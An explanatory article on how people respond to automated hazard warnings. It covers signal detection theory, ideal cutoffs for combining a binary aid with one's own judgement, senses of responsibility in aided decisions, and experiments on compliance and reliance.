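# Responses to Automated Hazard Warnings and Responsibility in Aided Decisions

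## Warning systems, signal detection and the senses of responsibility

A dynamic hazard warning is a signal that a sensor-based system gives when its readings indicate a possible danger. Smoke detectors, collision alert systems in cars, hospital bedside monitors and alarm panels in industrial control rooms all give such warnings. The signal tends to arrive while its recipient is busy with something else, and it is sometimes wrong, so the recipient has to decide how much weight to give it. Engineers want people to make this decision well. It also interests lawyers and philosophers, because a person who acts on a machine's output has in some sense shared the decision with the machine, and it is not obvious how to divide the credit or blame.

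*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) gives the example of a cockpit indicator that alerts the pilot to ice in the carburettor, the part of a piston engine that mixes fuel with air. Enough ice there can stop the engine. When the light goes on, the pilot can turn on the heating that melts the ice, watch the engine more closely for a while, or conclude that the light is wrong and fly on. "Dynamic" describes the signal, which changes as conditions change, and not the pilot's habits, which also change over time.

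A printed placard in the same cockpit, reminding pilots that carburettors can ice up in damp air, is a static warning, like the label on a bottle of bleach. Smith's *On-product Warnings as Reminders* gives the accepted purposes of such labels as informing people and preventing injury or damage, and adds Wogalter and Laughery's suggestion that they also remind people who already know the hazard. A label can do all of this without any information about current conditions. Unlike the indicator, whose light amounts to a claim about the carburettor's current state, the placard cannot give a false alarm, because it is true on dry days as well as damp ones.

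### Why warning systems err

Suppose the indicator works from a sensor whose reading tends to rise when ice forms. The reading also varies for other reasons, such as the weather or the sensor's age. Over many flights, the readings with ice form one bell curve and the readings without ice form another, and the two overlap. Somebody has to choose the reading at which the light goes on. Wherever they set it, the light will go on during some flights without ice and stay off during some flights with ice.

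Four things can therefore happen. The light may go on when there is ice (a hit, or true positive) or when there is none (a false alarm, or false positive). It may stay off when there is no ice (a correct rejection, or true negative) or when there is some (a miss, or false negative). Lowering the threshold turns misses into hits but also turns correct rejections into false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No setting removes both kinds of error as long as the curves overlap.

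Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical treatment of this problem. Psychologists, radar engineers and medical researchers all use it, and they call the event to be detected the "signal" and its absence "noise". It is useful mainly because it separates a detector's quality from its readiness to give an alarm. Quality is the detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance between the means of the signal and noise curves in standard deviations. A better sensor has a higher d′. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide, so the readings cannot distinguish signal from noise.

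Readiness to give an alarm is the response criterion, β. For any reading one can ask how much more probable it would be with a hazard than without one. That ratio is the likelihood ratio, and β is the value of it above which the detector responds "signal". The cutoff is the same boundary expressed as a reading. The two are easy to convert if both curves are normal and equally wide. Measure readings in standard deviations from the midpoint between the means, so that the noise curve centres on −d′/2 and the signal curve on +d′/2. Dividing the height of the signal curve by the height of the noise curve at a reading x gives

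likelihood ratio = e^(d′x)

and a cutoff at c therefore corresponds to β = e^(d′c), or c = ln β / d′. With β = 1 the cutoff sits exactly at the midpoint. With β below 1 it slides towards the noise curve, and the detector gives alarms on weaker evidence.

Some figures make this less abstract. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, simulated quality control in a factory where 40% of the items were defective. A defective item takes the place of the ice, and a red indication takes the place of the cockpit light. Their participants worked with three different classification systems:

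| System | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.0, β = 1 | 69% | 31% | 31% | 69% | 60% | 77% |
| d′ = 2.3, β = 1 | 87% | 13% | 13% | 87% | 82% | 91% |
| d′ = 2.3, β = 0.03 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 65% | 35% | 51% | 99% |

The first two systems have the same criterion but differ in sensitivity, and the more sensitive one makes fewer errors of both kinds. The last two are equally sensitive and differ only in criterion. For the last system, the formula puts the cutoff about one and a half standard deviations below the midpoint, so it lets almost no defective items through but gives a red indication for nearly two thirds of the good ones.

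The last two columns matter most to the person in front of the light. Hit and false-alarm rates start from the true state of the world, which the user does not know. The user knows only whether the light is on. The positive predictive value is the probability that there is a hazard given an alarm, and the negative predictive value is the probability that there is none given no alarm. If p is the share of occasions with a hazard, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

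positive predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

negative predictive value = (1 − p)(1 − F) / ((1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H))

A red indication from the system with the loose threshold is correct only slightly more than half the time, while a green one is almost always correct. A user might sensibly treat the two differently, which is one reason Meyer distinguishes compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (not acting while the system is silent).

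Both formulas contain p, so the predictive values depend on how common the hazard is as well as on the detector. A defect rate of 40% is convenient in a laboratory, but many real hazards are far rarer. Suppose ice forms on one flight in a hundred, and the indicator has the sensitivity and criterion of the middle row. Of 10,000 flights, 100 have ice, and the light goes on for 87 of them. The other 9,900 have no ice, but at a false-alarm rate of 13% the light goes on for 1,287 of them. Only about 6% of the alarms are true, compared with 82% in the factory for a detector with the same sensitivity and criterion.

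The designer could raise the cutoff to prevent false alarms, but on the same two bell curves, the indicator would miss about two thirds of the ice once the cutoff was high enough for half of the alarms to be true. A pilot who ignores the warning light may therefore have understood the system correctly.

### Two detectors and one decision

The pilot has evidence besides the light, such as whether the engine is running roughly and whether the air outside is cold and damp. Douer and Meyer, following earlier work in signal detection, treat an aided decision as the joint work of two imperfect detectors, a human and an automated system. Both respond to the same state of the world, but each has its own sensitivity and criterion. In the factory simulation, the human's evidence was the height of a rectangle on a screen, which tended to be taller for defective items, and the system contributed a small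 square that turned red or green.

The system gives the user a single bit, alarm or no alarm, so the user never learns whether the reading was far above the cutoff or barely over it. The user's own evidence comes in degrees. Because the user sees the system's output before choosing, the final decision can draw on both that output and the user's own evidence, while the output is based only on the system's reading.

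How much the second detector adds depends on where its information comes from. If the pilot's only evidence were a dial connected to the warning light's sensor, the dial would be wrong whenever the light was, so checking it would add nothing. At the opposite extreme, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, assume that the two detectors' errors are unrelated. Their example is a weapon system in which the machine and its operator identify targets by different physical traits, such as an electromagnetic signature and an optical one. Most real cases probably fall between these extremes, because weather that causes sensor errors may well mislead a pilot too.

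The two detectors can also reflect different priorities. A designer sets the system's criterion in advance, based on how bad the designer or the designer's employer thinks a miss is compared with a false alarm. A manufacturer that fears lawsuits over missed hazards may set it very low. The pilot who hears the resulting alarms might have preferred a different criterion but can change only the response to them. Meyer sorts the influences on that response into normative, task and operator factors. Signal detection theory mostly covers the normative factors, that is, what response would be best given the odds and the stakes.

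### Four senses of responsibility

An operator may have no evidence apart from the warning. For example, an operator in a chemical plant might have one instruction, to press the stop button whenever a red light goes on, and no gauge or view of the machinery. One night a faulty sensor sets off the light, she presses the button, and the sudden halt injures a worker further down the line. Is she responsible for the injury?

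The question of who is responsible has no single answer, because the word "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four of them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson reproduces in full in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because it was his duty (role responsibility). He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, although he held the winter storms responsible (causal responsibility). Doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane (capacity responsibility), and the courts then held him responsible, meaning that he was liable (liability responsibility). Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, later distinguished six senses, adding responsibility as a virtue of character and responsibility for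 outcomes. Writers on automation usually use a list adapted from Hart's: role, causal, legal and moral responsibility.

The operator's role responsibility is the duty that came with her job, and it existed before anything went wrong. Her causal responsibility is what her action contributed to the injury. Legal responsibility concerns who faces a penalty or has to pay, and a court might well assign it to the plant's owner or the sensor's maker instead. Moral responsibility concerns whether she deserves blame. Philosophers distinguish this from duty and causation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* does, and often tie it to control and knowledge. She could not have known that the light was wrong, so it is hard to blame her for much. In Johnson's starker example, someone who unknowingly presses a button that sets off a bomb is causally responsible for the damage,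 whether or not they deserve blame.

The senses of responsibility are connected, though people disagree about how closely. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats causal responsibility as a necessary condition for both moral responsibility and legal liability. Johnson allows for strict liability, which she describes as liability for events to which a person has no causal connection. But in her example, a company pays for harm from a defective product it made, despite having taken every precaution. This looks more like liability without fault than liability without causation, so Porter and colleagues' condition still seems reasonable for operators and warning systems. They also argue that a machine can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. If that is right, a small causal share for the human does not shift the blame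 to the machine, and the blame may fall on a designer, an employer or nobody.

Causal responsibility has two versions, and the example of the operator with the button shows how much they can differ. Porter and colleagues use a threshold, under which being one of an event's causes is enough to be causally responsible for it. They suggest testing whether the action was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The lit lamp, the button press and a working stop mechanism together sufficed to halt the line, and without the press the other two would not have. The operator was therefore a cause. By the same reasoning, so was the sensor fault, and the test cannot determine which contributed more.

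Douer and Meyer quantify responsibility by asking how much of the human's action remains uncertain once the machine's output is known. They express the answer as a ratio of entropies, entropy being a measure of uncertainty. Anyone who can see the light can predict whether this operator will press the button, so her share of responsibility is zero, even though stopping the line was her whole job. Some readers will find zero too low, because she could have chosen not to press the button. The figure is easier to accept as a description of what she added to the light's information, which was nothing, than as a judgement on her.

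Douer and Meyer compare three measures of causal responsibility in this graded sense: the share an ideal user would have, the share people show in their actual behaviour, and the share they believe they have. None of these measures determines who had which duty, who should pay or who deserves blame. But researchers can use them to ask, with some precision, how much weight people such as the pilot and the operator give a warning compared with the weight it deserves, and how much of the decision is still theirs once they have given it that weight.

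## How an ideal user should respond to a warning

When the carburettor light described above goes on, it is right only about 6% of the time, so a pilot who turns on the heating at every alarm does so needlessly about fifteen times for each time it is useful. This is worthwhile if undetected ice is likely to bring the aircraft down, but not if the ice usually melts without trouble. The best response therefore depends on the consequences of each choice as well as the probability of ice. An ideal user is someone who knows both and combines them without error.

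In the factory simulation by Douer and Meyer, 40% of the items are defective. The inspector earns one point for rejecting a defective item or accepting an intact one, loses one point for rejecting an intact item (a false alarm), and loses two for accepting a defective one (a miss). The larger penalty represents a manufacturer that would rather scrap a good item than deliver a bad one.

### Odds, stakes and the criterion

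With these payoffs, an inspector who cannot see the item at all has the same expected score whether they reject or accept it. Rejecting it has an expected score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 points, and accepting it has an expected score of 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 points.

To get a general rule, let P be the probability that the item is defective and V the value of an outcome, with the subscripts TP, TN, FP and FN for true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. Rejecting the item is better whenever

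P × (V_TP − V_FN) > (1 − P) × (V_TN − V_FP)

The left side is the advantage of rejecting a defective item over accepting it, multiplied by the chance that the item is defective. The right side is the advantage of accepting an intact item over rejecting it, multiplied by the chance that the item is intact. In the factory these advantages are 3 and 2, so rejecting is better when P exceeds 2/5, or 40%. The choice was a toss-up because exactly 40% of the items are defective.

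Now let the inspector look. The item's height is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its effect on the odds. The odds of a defect after seeing the height are the odds before, P/(1 − P), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of that height. Putting the new odds into the inequality and moving everything except the likelihood ratio to the other side gives the rule that Douer and Meyer use: reject the item if its likelihood ratio is above

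β = [(1 − P)/P] × [(V_TN − V_FP)/(V_TP − V_FN)]

The first factor is the odds against a hazard, and the second reflects the stakes. In the factory, β = 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. β rises when the hazard is rarer and falls when a miss is more harmful. If ice is present on one flight in a hundred, the first factor is 99, so β would be near 1 only if missing ice were very harmful.

### A cutoff for red and a cutoff for green

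The system's light changes P before the inspector judges the item. The system with d′ = 2.3 and β = 1 has a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 13% (more exactly, 87.5% and 12.5%), so a red light is seven times as probable for a defective item as for an intact one. A red light therefore multiplies the odds of a defect by seven, from 2:3 to 14:3, and raises the probability from 40% to about 82%. A green light divides the odds by seven, to 2:21, and lowers the probability to about 9%.

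The inspector then uses the same formula with the new probability in place of the old. After red, β is (0.18/0.82) × (2/3), or about 1/7. After green, it is about 7. The cutoff is again ln β divided by d′, but here d′ is the inspector's own, because the cutoff applies to the inspector's evidence. For an inspector with d′ = 1, the best cutoff is about −1.95 after a red light and +1.95 after a green one.

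These standards are demanding. The average intact item lies at −0.5 on this scale, so after a red light the inspector should accept only items almost 1.5 standard deviations shorter than that. After a green light, the inspector should reject only items longer than the average defective item by the same margin. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this way of using an aid a "contingent cutoff" strategy and credits it to Robinson and Sorkin (1985).

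Meyer and Kuchar (2020) point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that the ideal gap between the two cutoffs, measured in ln β, depends only on how well the system tells signals from noise, not on the user's skill or the payoffs. An inspector with d′ = 2.3 should change β by the same factor of seven in each direction, but the cutoffs move only to −0.85 and +0.85 because that inspector's own evidence is stronger. Higher stakes shift both cutoffs together. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, user and aid both have a d′ of 1 and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. The user's best cutoff is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alarm and +0.31 after silence.

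In that example, the absence of an alarm moves the cutoff further than an alarm does, because the aid's threshold is slightly loose. The factory system with β = 0.03 is a more extreme case. It flags so many intact items that an inspector with d′ = 1 should move the cutoff only to about −0.43 after a red light. After a green light, the inspector should move it to about +4.5, which practically no item reaches. The inspector should therefore judge red items almost as if there were no light and accept nearly every green one.

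An ideal user's response to an alarm depends only on the probability of a hazard after an alarm, and the response to silence only on the probability of a hazard after silence. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler take from Meyer's analysis the normative result that compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance only on the negative predictive value. An inspector who finds that green lights are often wrong has no reason to treat red ones differently if red lights are right as often as before.

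Someone with no independent evidence has no cutoff to move. The chemical plant operator with the stop button should act on every alarm if the light raises the probability of danger past the break-even point, and on none otherwise. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) applies the same rule to non-destructive evaluation, the testing of structures for damage without harming them. In its example, a detection justifies a repair only if the probability of detection is more than 2.11 times the probability of a false alarm. The 2.11 corresponds to β.

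A user who cannot tell true alarms from false ones does better to follow all of them or none than to follow them about as often as they are right, which psychologists call probability matching. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) explain in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that such a user gains nothing by ignoring some alarms at random. An inspector who rejected a random 82% of the red items would be right on about 71% of them, against 82% for one who rejected them all.

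### What the combination is worth

The accuracies below were calculated, not measured in an experiment. The calculations assume normal distributions, the factory's odds and payoffs, systems with β = 1, and user and system errors that are independent given the item's true state.

| User's d′ | System's d′ | Best cutoffs (red, green) | User alone | Always following the light | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
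| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.81, +0.81 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 74.2% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | −1.95, +1.95 | 69.1% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | −0.35, +0.35 | 87.5% | 69.1% | 88.8% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.85, +0.85 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 93.2% |

The second row is the striking one. The light takes the weaker inspector from 69.1% to 87.5%, and the inspector's own judgement, used perfectly, adds another 0.3 percentage points. Out of 1,000 items, this ideal inspector overrules the light on about 16, and is right on nine of them and wrong on six or seven. In points per 100 items, the inspector earns about 26 alone, 70.0 by always following the light and 70.7 by combining the two ideally. (The criterion maximises points, not accuracy. An inspector working alone who cared only about being right could reach about 70.5% by rejecting slightly fewer items.)

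Two detectors of equal quality gain much more from each other, as the first and last rows show. Meyer and Kuchar also find, across a wide range of sensitivities, that combining user and aid helps most when the two are about equally good and very little when one is far better.

Part of the loss comes from reducing the system's reading to a light. If the inspector could see the reading itself, the best combined sensitivity would be √(d′_H² + d′_A²), where H stands for the human and A for the aid. For the second row that is about 2.5, which would raise accuracy to 89.5%. When the inspector sees only the light, Meyer and Kuchar approximate the combined sensitivity as √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 d′_H d′_A). This gives 2.37 here, close to the 2.33 that corresponds to an accuracy of 87.8%.

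Such a small gain is easy to lose. If the weaker inspector moves both cutoffs in the right direction but only half as far as the formula requires, accuracy drops to 85.3%, below the 87.5% achieved by following the light blindly. The inspector has to make at least three quarters of the ideal shift before looking at the items improves on the light alone. Moving the cutoffs too far does almost no harm, since accuracy never falls below 87.5%.

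For the skilled inspector with a poor system, in the third row, overreacting to the light does more harm than ignoring it. Ignoring it lowers accuracy by little more than one percentage point, whereas moving the cutoffs three times as far as they should go lowers accuracy to 84.8%. An instruction to "trust the system more" could therefore harm this inspector, although it would help the first.

### Task and operator factors

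Meyer classifies the odds, the stakes and the quality of the detectors as normative factors. His task factors can be read as covering the work that surrounds the warning, and his operator factors as covering what a particular person knows, believes and can do. Both kinds of factor affect the response, and some of them also change what the best response is. The ideal user described above has perfect knowledge, unlimited time and no other tasks.

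Real users must estimate the error rates, and this operator factor matters even for someone who reasons perfectly. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey gave each of five groups an alarm that was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Participants first practised on 100 containers in a simulated chemical plant and heard a sound after each wrong response. They then filled in a table of how many alarms had been right and wrong. They had a good general idea of how often the alarm was right, but on average the 70% and 90% groups underestimated it and the 10% group overestimated it.

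An error of this kind produces the wrong cutoff. A factory inspector who thinks that a red light is right 70% of the time, when the true figure is 82%, will calculate a cutoff of −1.25 instead of −1.95, and so will give the light too little weight despite reasoning correctly. Even perfect counting would leave some doubt, because 100 items produce only 42 or 43 red lights, and an estimate based on so few has a standard error of about six percentage points. Reliability is much harder to estimate when hazards are rare. If ice forms on one flight in a hundred, a pilot might fly for years before learning anything about how often the indicator misses it.

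Time pressure is a task factor, and the formula can account for some of it. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants also had to order chemicals, earning 1.5 points for each correct order, and every alarm they ignored left more time for that. If rejecting an item in the factory took time worth half a point, V_TP and V_FP would each fall by half a point, and β would rise from 1 to 1.5. Ignoring more alarms would then be the correct response to time pressure, and not necessarily a sign of distrust.

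Haste also makes people see less, however, which has the opposite effect. An inspector who only glances at each item may have a d′ of 0.5 instead of 1, and should then set the cutoffs twice as far apart and rely more on the light. The derivation also assumes that the user's d′ is the same whether the light is red or green, which may not hold. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto whose data suggest that people detect signals differently when an alert is present, perhaps because they pay more attention.

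The formula also covers only two actions. Manzey and colleagues add a third, cross-checking the alarm against other data before deciding. In the factory, rejecting a red item without checking it earns 0.65 points on average. A perfect check would raise that to 1, so checking is worthwhile if the deduction for it is less than 0.35 points. For a green item, the limit is 0.26. A check is most valuable at the break-even probability of 40%, where it is worth 1.2 points, and its value falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 100%. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most when alarms were most uncertain, but their participants kept checking nearly every alarm even when nine in ten were false.

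The same logic applies to looking at the rectangle, which is also a check. For the weaker inspector with the better system, looking adds 0.7 points per 100 items, or 0.007 points per look. If looking takes any noticeable effort, the ideal inspector follows the light without looking at the rectangle.

The consequences of an error can also depend on the warning light. An employer may forgive an inspector for passing a defective item with a green light but discipline the inspector for passing one with a red light. Meyer and Kuchar assume that payoffs do not depend on the warning and are the same for the user and the organisation. When neither assumption holds, an inspector may reject far more red-light items than the factory wants and still be acting sensibly, given the penalties.

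Correlated errors are harder to accommodate because the derivation of the two-cutoff rule assumes there are none. The rule multiplies the evidence from the light by the evidence from the item's height, which is correct only if errors in the two are independent. If a smudge on an item misleads both the sensor and the inspector, an inspector who follows the rule counts the smudge twice.

In the earlier case where the weaker inspector sees the system's full reading, if the correlation between the two sets of errors reached about 0.43, the inspector's own view would add nothing, and the best possible accuracy would fall from 89.5% to the system's own 87.5%. Meyer and Kuchar expect users and aids to receive correlated information often, so they conclude that their estimates of the maximum benefit are probably too high.

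## Compliance, reliance and trust

Meyer uses "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for not acting while the system is silent. Reliance also includes not checking, and a signal that all is well counts as silence. The ideal user has one cutoff for items that follow an alarm and another for items that follow silence, and a change in the system may require moving only one of them.

Suppose a pilot checks for carburettor ice every ten minutes, and a mechanic then fits the indicator. If she now turns on the heating whenever the light comes on but keeps up her ten-minute checks while it is dark, she complies without relying. A second pilot with the same habit stops checking while the light is dark. When it comes on, he assumes it is probably a false alarm and only resumes his ten-minute checks, so he relies without complying. Compliance and reliance are both changes from what the pilot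 would have done without the indicator. A third pilot, who never checked for ice and ignores the light, shows neither, although on a flight without alarms he would behave just like the second.

Either pattern can be sensible. With the factory system's loose threshold, the weaker inspector should show almost complete reliance and very little compliance. The reverse is sensible with a very strict threshold, where alarms are few but nearly always right.

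### Responding to a warning that carries no information

The distinction grew out of an experiment reported in Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students did a task that resembled controlling a production process. They had to detect a visual signal and sort what they saw accordingly, with a binary warning indicator to help them. Meyer varied the warning's validity (how much information it gave about the signal) and its proximity to the stimulus the students were judging. Some students had a non-valid warning. For some, the warning was integrated with the continuous information on which they based their own judgement.

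A warning that is equally likely with or without a signal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so an ideal user would not move the cutoff in response to it. The students' performance improved during the experiment, and they partly adjusted to the validity of the warning, but they kept responding to non-valid warnings until the end. These warnings were particularly hard to ignore when integrated with the continuous information, presumably because the students could not look at one without seeing the other. The students with valid warnings did not make the best use of them either.

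Suppose the factory inspector with a d′ of 1, who classifies 69.1% of items correctly alone, is given a light that turns red at random for half of the items. If the inspector moves the cutoff by one standard deviation in the direction the light indicates each time, accuracy falls to about 62%. The inspector both complies and relies, even though the light gives no information about the items. How much a person complies with a system is therefore no evidence that the system deserves compliance.

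Meyer proposed from these results that users' trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. In his conceptual paper three years later, he instead described them as two forms of response to the system. The later wording is safer because a person's responses depend on more than trust.

### How to measure the two responses

Counting how often people do what an alarm calls for can overstate their compliance. An inspector who never looks at the light is not complying with it, but will still reject many of the items it marks red, because the inspector's eyes and the system's sensor respond to the same defects. With the factory system that has a d′ of 2.3 and β = 1, an inspector who ignores the light agrees with about 62% of the red indications if the inspector's own d′ is 1, and about 74% if it is 2.3.

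Ideal use of the light would raise the two agreement rates to about 98% and 87%. A 74% agreement rate could come from a skilled inspector who ignores the light or from a less skilled one who gives it some weight, but not enough. To tell them apart, an observer has to know how often the same inspector would have rejected the same items without the light.

Time can reveal what agreement hides. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they monitored a gauge. The gauge had to stay within a range that changed on every trial, for example 5,500 plus or minus 800, so the students had to do some mental arithmetic to know whether it had strayed. If it had, they were to press a key. After practice there were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of them with a failure. One group worked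 without an aid. The other three had an automated voice alert with the following record:

| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect. Those whose aid was prone to false alarms responded to 93% of its true alarms, nearly as many as the 96% in the group with a perfect aid. But they took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds in the perfect-aid group. Students without any aid noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students with frequent false alarms were checking the gauge before they agreed with the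 aid, though far from perfectly, since they also agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

Reliance is harder to observe because it consists largely of things people do not do. Dixon and colleagues measured it through the joystick task, because a student who relies on the aid's silence can give the drifting target full attention, while one who keeps glancing at the gauge will steer worse. They recorded steering errors only in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues measured reliance more directly. They tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated unmanned aircraft to see how much they looked at the instruments the aid was supposed to watch.

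The most exact method uses the cutoffs themselves. Wiczorek and colleagues compute each one from a person's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, where z converts a rate into standard deviations of the normal curve:

C = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

This is the cutoff measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. They compute it separately for trials without any aid, trials after an alarm and trials after an all-clear, and then take two differences:

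compliance = C(no aid) − C(alarm)

reliance = C(all-clear) − C(no aid)

Suppose an inspector working alone rejects 69% of the defective items and 31% of the intact ones, which gives a cutoff of 0. When the light is red, the same inspector rejects 90% of the defective items and 60% of the intact ones. The cutoff is now about −0.77, so compliance is 0.77. The ideal compliance for this inspector with the better factory system was 1.95, so the inspector adjusts in the right direction but by less than half the ideal amount.

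Researchers in this field did not yet usually subtract an unaided baseline. Wiczorek and colleagues took the idea from work on physicians' responses to clinical reminders. With the baseline subtracted, a score of zero means that the warnings did not change how people responded. Without a baseline, a comparison between two warning systems can show that people comply more with one than with the other, but not whether they comply with either.

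However, the method requires a record of whether the hazard was present each time, and enough misses and false alarms to estimate a person's hit rate and false-alarm rate for each signal. A person who follows every red light has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, so the researcher has to adjust the rates before calculating a cutoff. If ice forms on one flight in a hundred, no airline could collect enough cases from one pilot to calculate one. Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly have to rely on response rates, response times and any information they can find about how people behaved before the system was introduced.

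### Do false alarms weaken reliance?

If real users kept compliance and reliance as separate as an ideal user does, a designer who lowered a system's alarm threshold could expect them to give less weight to alarms and relax more during silence. But if the additional false alarms also make people doubt the silence, the designer loses some of the benefit of fewer misses.

Dixon and Wickens found the first hints of this in experiments published in 2006. Their pilots flew a simulated unmanned aircraft, searched for targets on the ground and monitored four gauges with the help of an auditory alert. More misses by the alert affected only the measures of reliance, whereas more false alarms appeared to affect both reliance and compliance. The evidence was weak because the measures of performance on the other tasks were not very sensitive, and Dixon and Wickens still described the two responses as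 relatively independent. The eye-tracking study by Wickens and colleagues also suggested that false alarms affect reliance. When false alarms were frequent, people looked more at the instruments and less at their other tasks, which they should have done only if they feared misses.

The joystick experiment was an attempt to settle the matter with many more errors and a continuous measure. The aid that gave frequent false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge while it was silent, but they evidently did not. Their average steering error before any alarm was 243, compared with 182 for the group whose aid was prone to misses. The average was 98 for the group with a perfect aid and 131 for the group with no aid. (Dixon and colleagues report these last two figures the other way round, but they probably swapped them, because they describe the perfect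 aid as the better condition.) The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, but the difference between the groups with frequent false alarms and with the perfect aid was clear. Misses did not reduce compliance. When the aid that was prone to misses did give an alarm, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid.

The steering errors may also reflect students preparing for the alarm. The aid prone to false alarms gave an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first twelve seconds. Students in this group knew that an alarm was almost certainly coming, that it would be wrong nearly half the time, and that judging it would require some arithmetic with the gauge. Looking at the gauge in advance would have been good preparation, even for a student who was sure that silence meant safety. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility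 but point out that the students responded slowly to the alarm, which would be unexpected if they had prepared. Still, preparation may have helped little with such an awkward gauge. Steering errors show where the students' attention went, but they cannot fully explain why.

Wiczorek and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring cutoffs. They also avoided perfect predictive values, which few real systems have. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures of nine digits, each shown for two seconds. Half of the pictures contained a 3. In two of the four blocks of trials, a red or green cue appeared two seconds before the picture. Each student had one of four cueing systems. In two of the systems, red cues were right 90% of the time and green cues were right either 75% or 95% of the time. In the other two, the rates for red and green were swapped.

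Compliance was above zero in every group where it was measured, and it did not differ detectably between students whose green cues were right 75% of the time and those whose green cues were right 95% of the time. Reliance was evident among students whose red cues were right 95% of the time, but it was not distinguishable from zero among those whose red cues were right only 75% of the time. Green cues were equally good in these two groups, so a user with an unaided d′ of 1, close to what these students had at the start, should have moved the cutoff by about 2.2 after a green cue in either group.

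Response times in the same experiment fitted this pattern. When the system's red cues were 95% accurate, students who saw a green cue correctly recognised that there was no target 0.94 seconds faster than in trials without cues. The difference was 0.42 seconds when red cues were 75% accurate.

A simple explanation would be that people form one overall impression of how good a system is. The system whose red cues were right 75% of the time was correct on about 81% of all trials, and the one with 95% was correct on about 92%, so perhaps students relied less on what was plainly a worse system. But the two systems that differed in their green cues had the same overall accuracies, 81% and 92%, and compliance did not change with them. An overall impression cannot explain the result unless reliance is also more fragile than compliance. (There were only 15 students in each group, so a modest effect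 of misses on compliance could have escaped notice.)

Researchers have offered two main reasons for the asymmetry. The first is that false alarms are more noticeable because they interrupt people, whereas a miss can pass unobserved. This is plausible for a cockpit light, but in the digit task both kinds of cue were visible and students received feedback after every trial, so it does not explain that result unless people paid more attention to red cues for another reason. The second is that people are more afraid of overlooking a hazard than of reacting to a false alarm, so when they doubt the system, they first become reluctant to rely on it when it gives no warning.

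Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in support of the second explanation. Compliance fell by about a quarter when the positive predictive value fell from 90% to 70%, and reliance fell by about as much when the negative predictive value fell only from 98% to 93%. This is weak evidence for a special fear of misses, because the two changes, though different in percentage points, are similar in odds. The odds that an alarm was right fell from 9 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, a factor of 3.9, and the odds that silence was right fell from 49 to 1 to about 13 to 1, a factor of 3.7. Since the ideal β is proportional to the odds, an ideal user would have adjusted about equally to both changes.

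Other results do not show the same asymmetry. Rice (2009) had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that recommended an answer. False alarms reduced compliance strongly and reliance somewhat, while misses reduced reliance strongly and compliance somewhat. In a flight simulation with 88 participants, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) found the separation that an ideal user would show.

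| Study | False alarms lower compliance | False alarms lower reliance | Misses lower compliance | Misses lower reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Wickens | Yes | Apparently | No | Yes |
| Dixon and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rice | Yes | Yes, less strongly | Yes, less strongly | Yes |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | Not compared | Yes | No | Not compared |
| Chancey and Handley | Yes | No | No | Yes |

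False alarms probably weaken reliance in many settings, but not all. Two of the four studies that found the effect came from the same laboratory and used similar tasks, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be. The studies also measured reliance in very different ways, from steering errors to cutoffs, so some of their disagreement may come from measuring different things.

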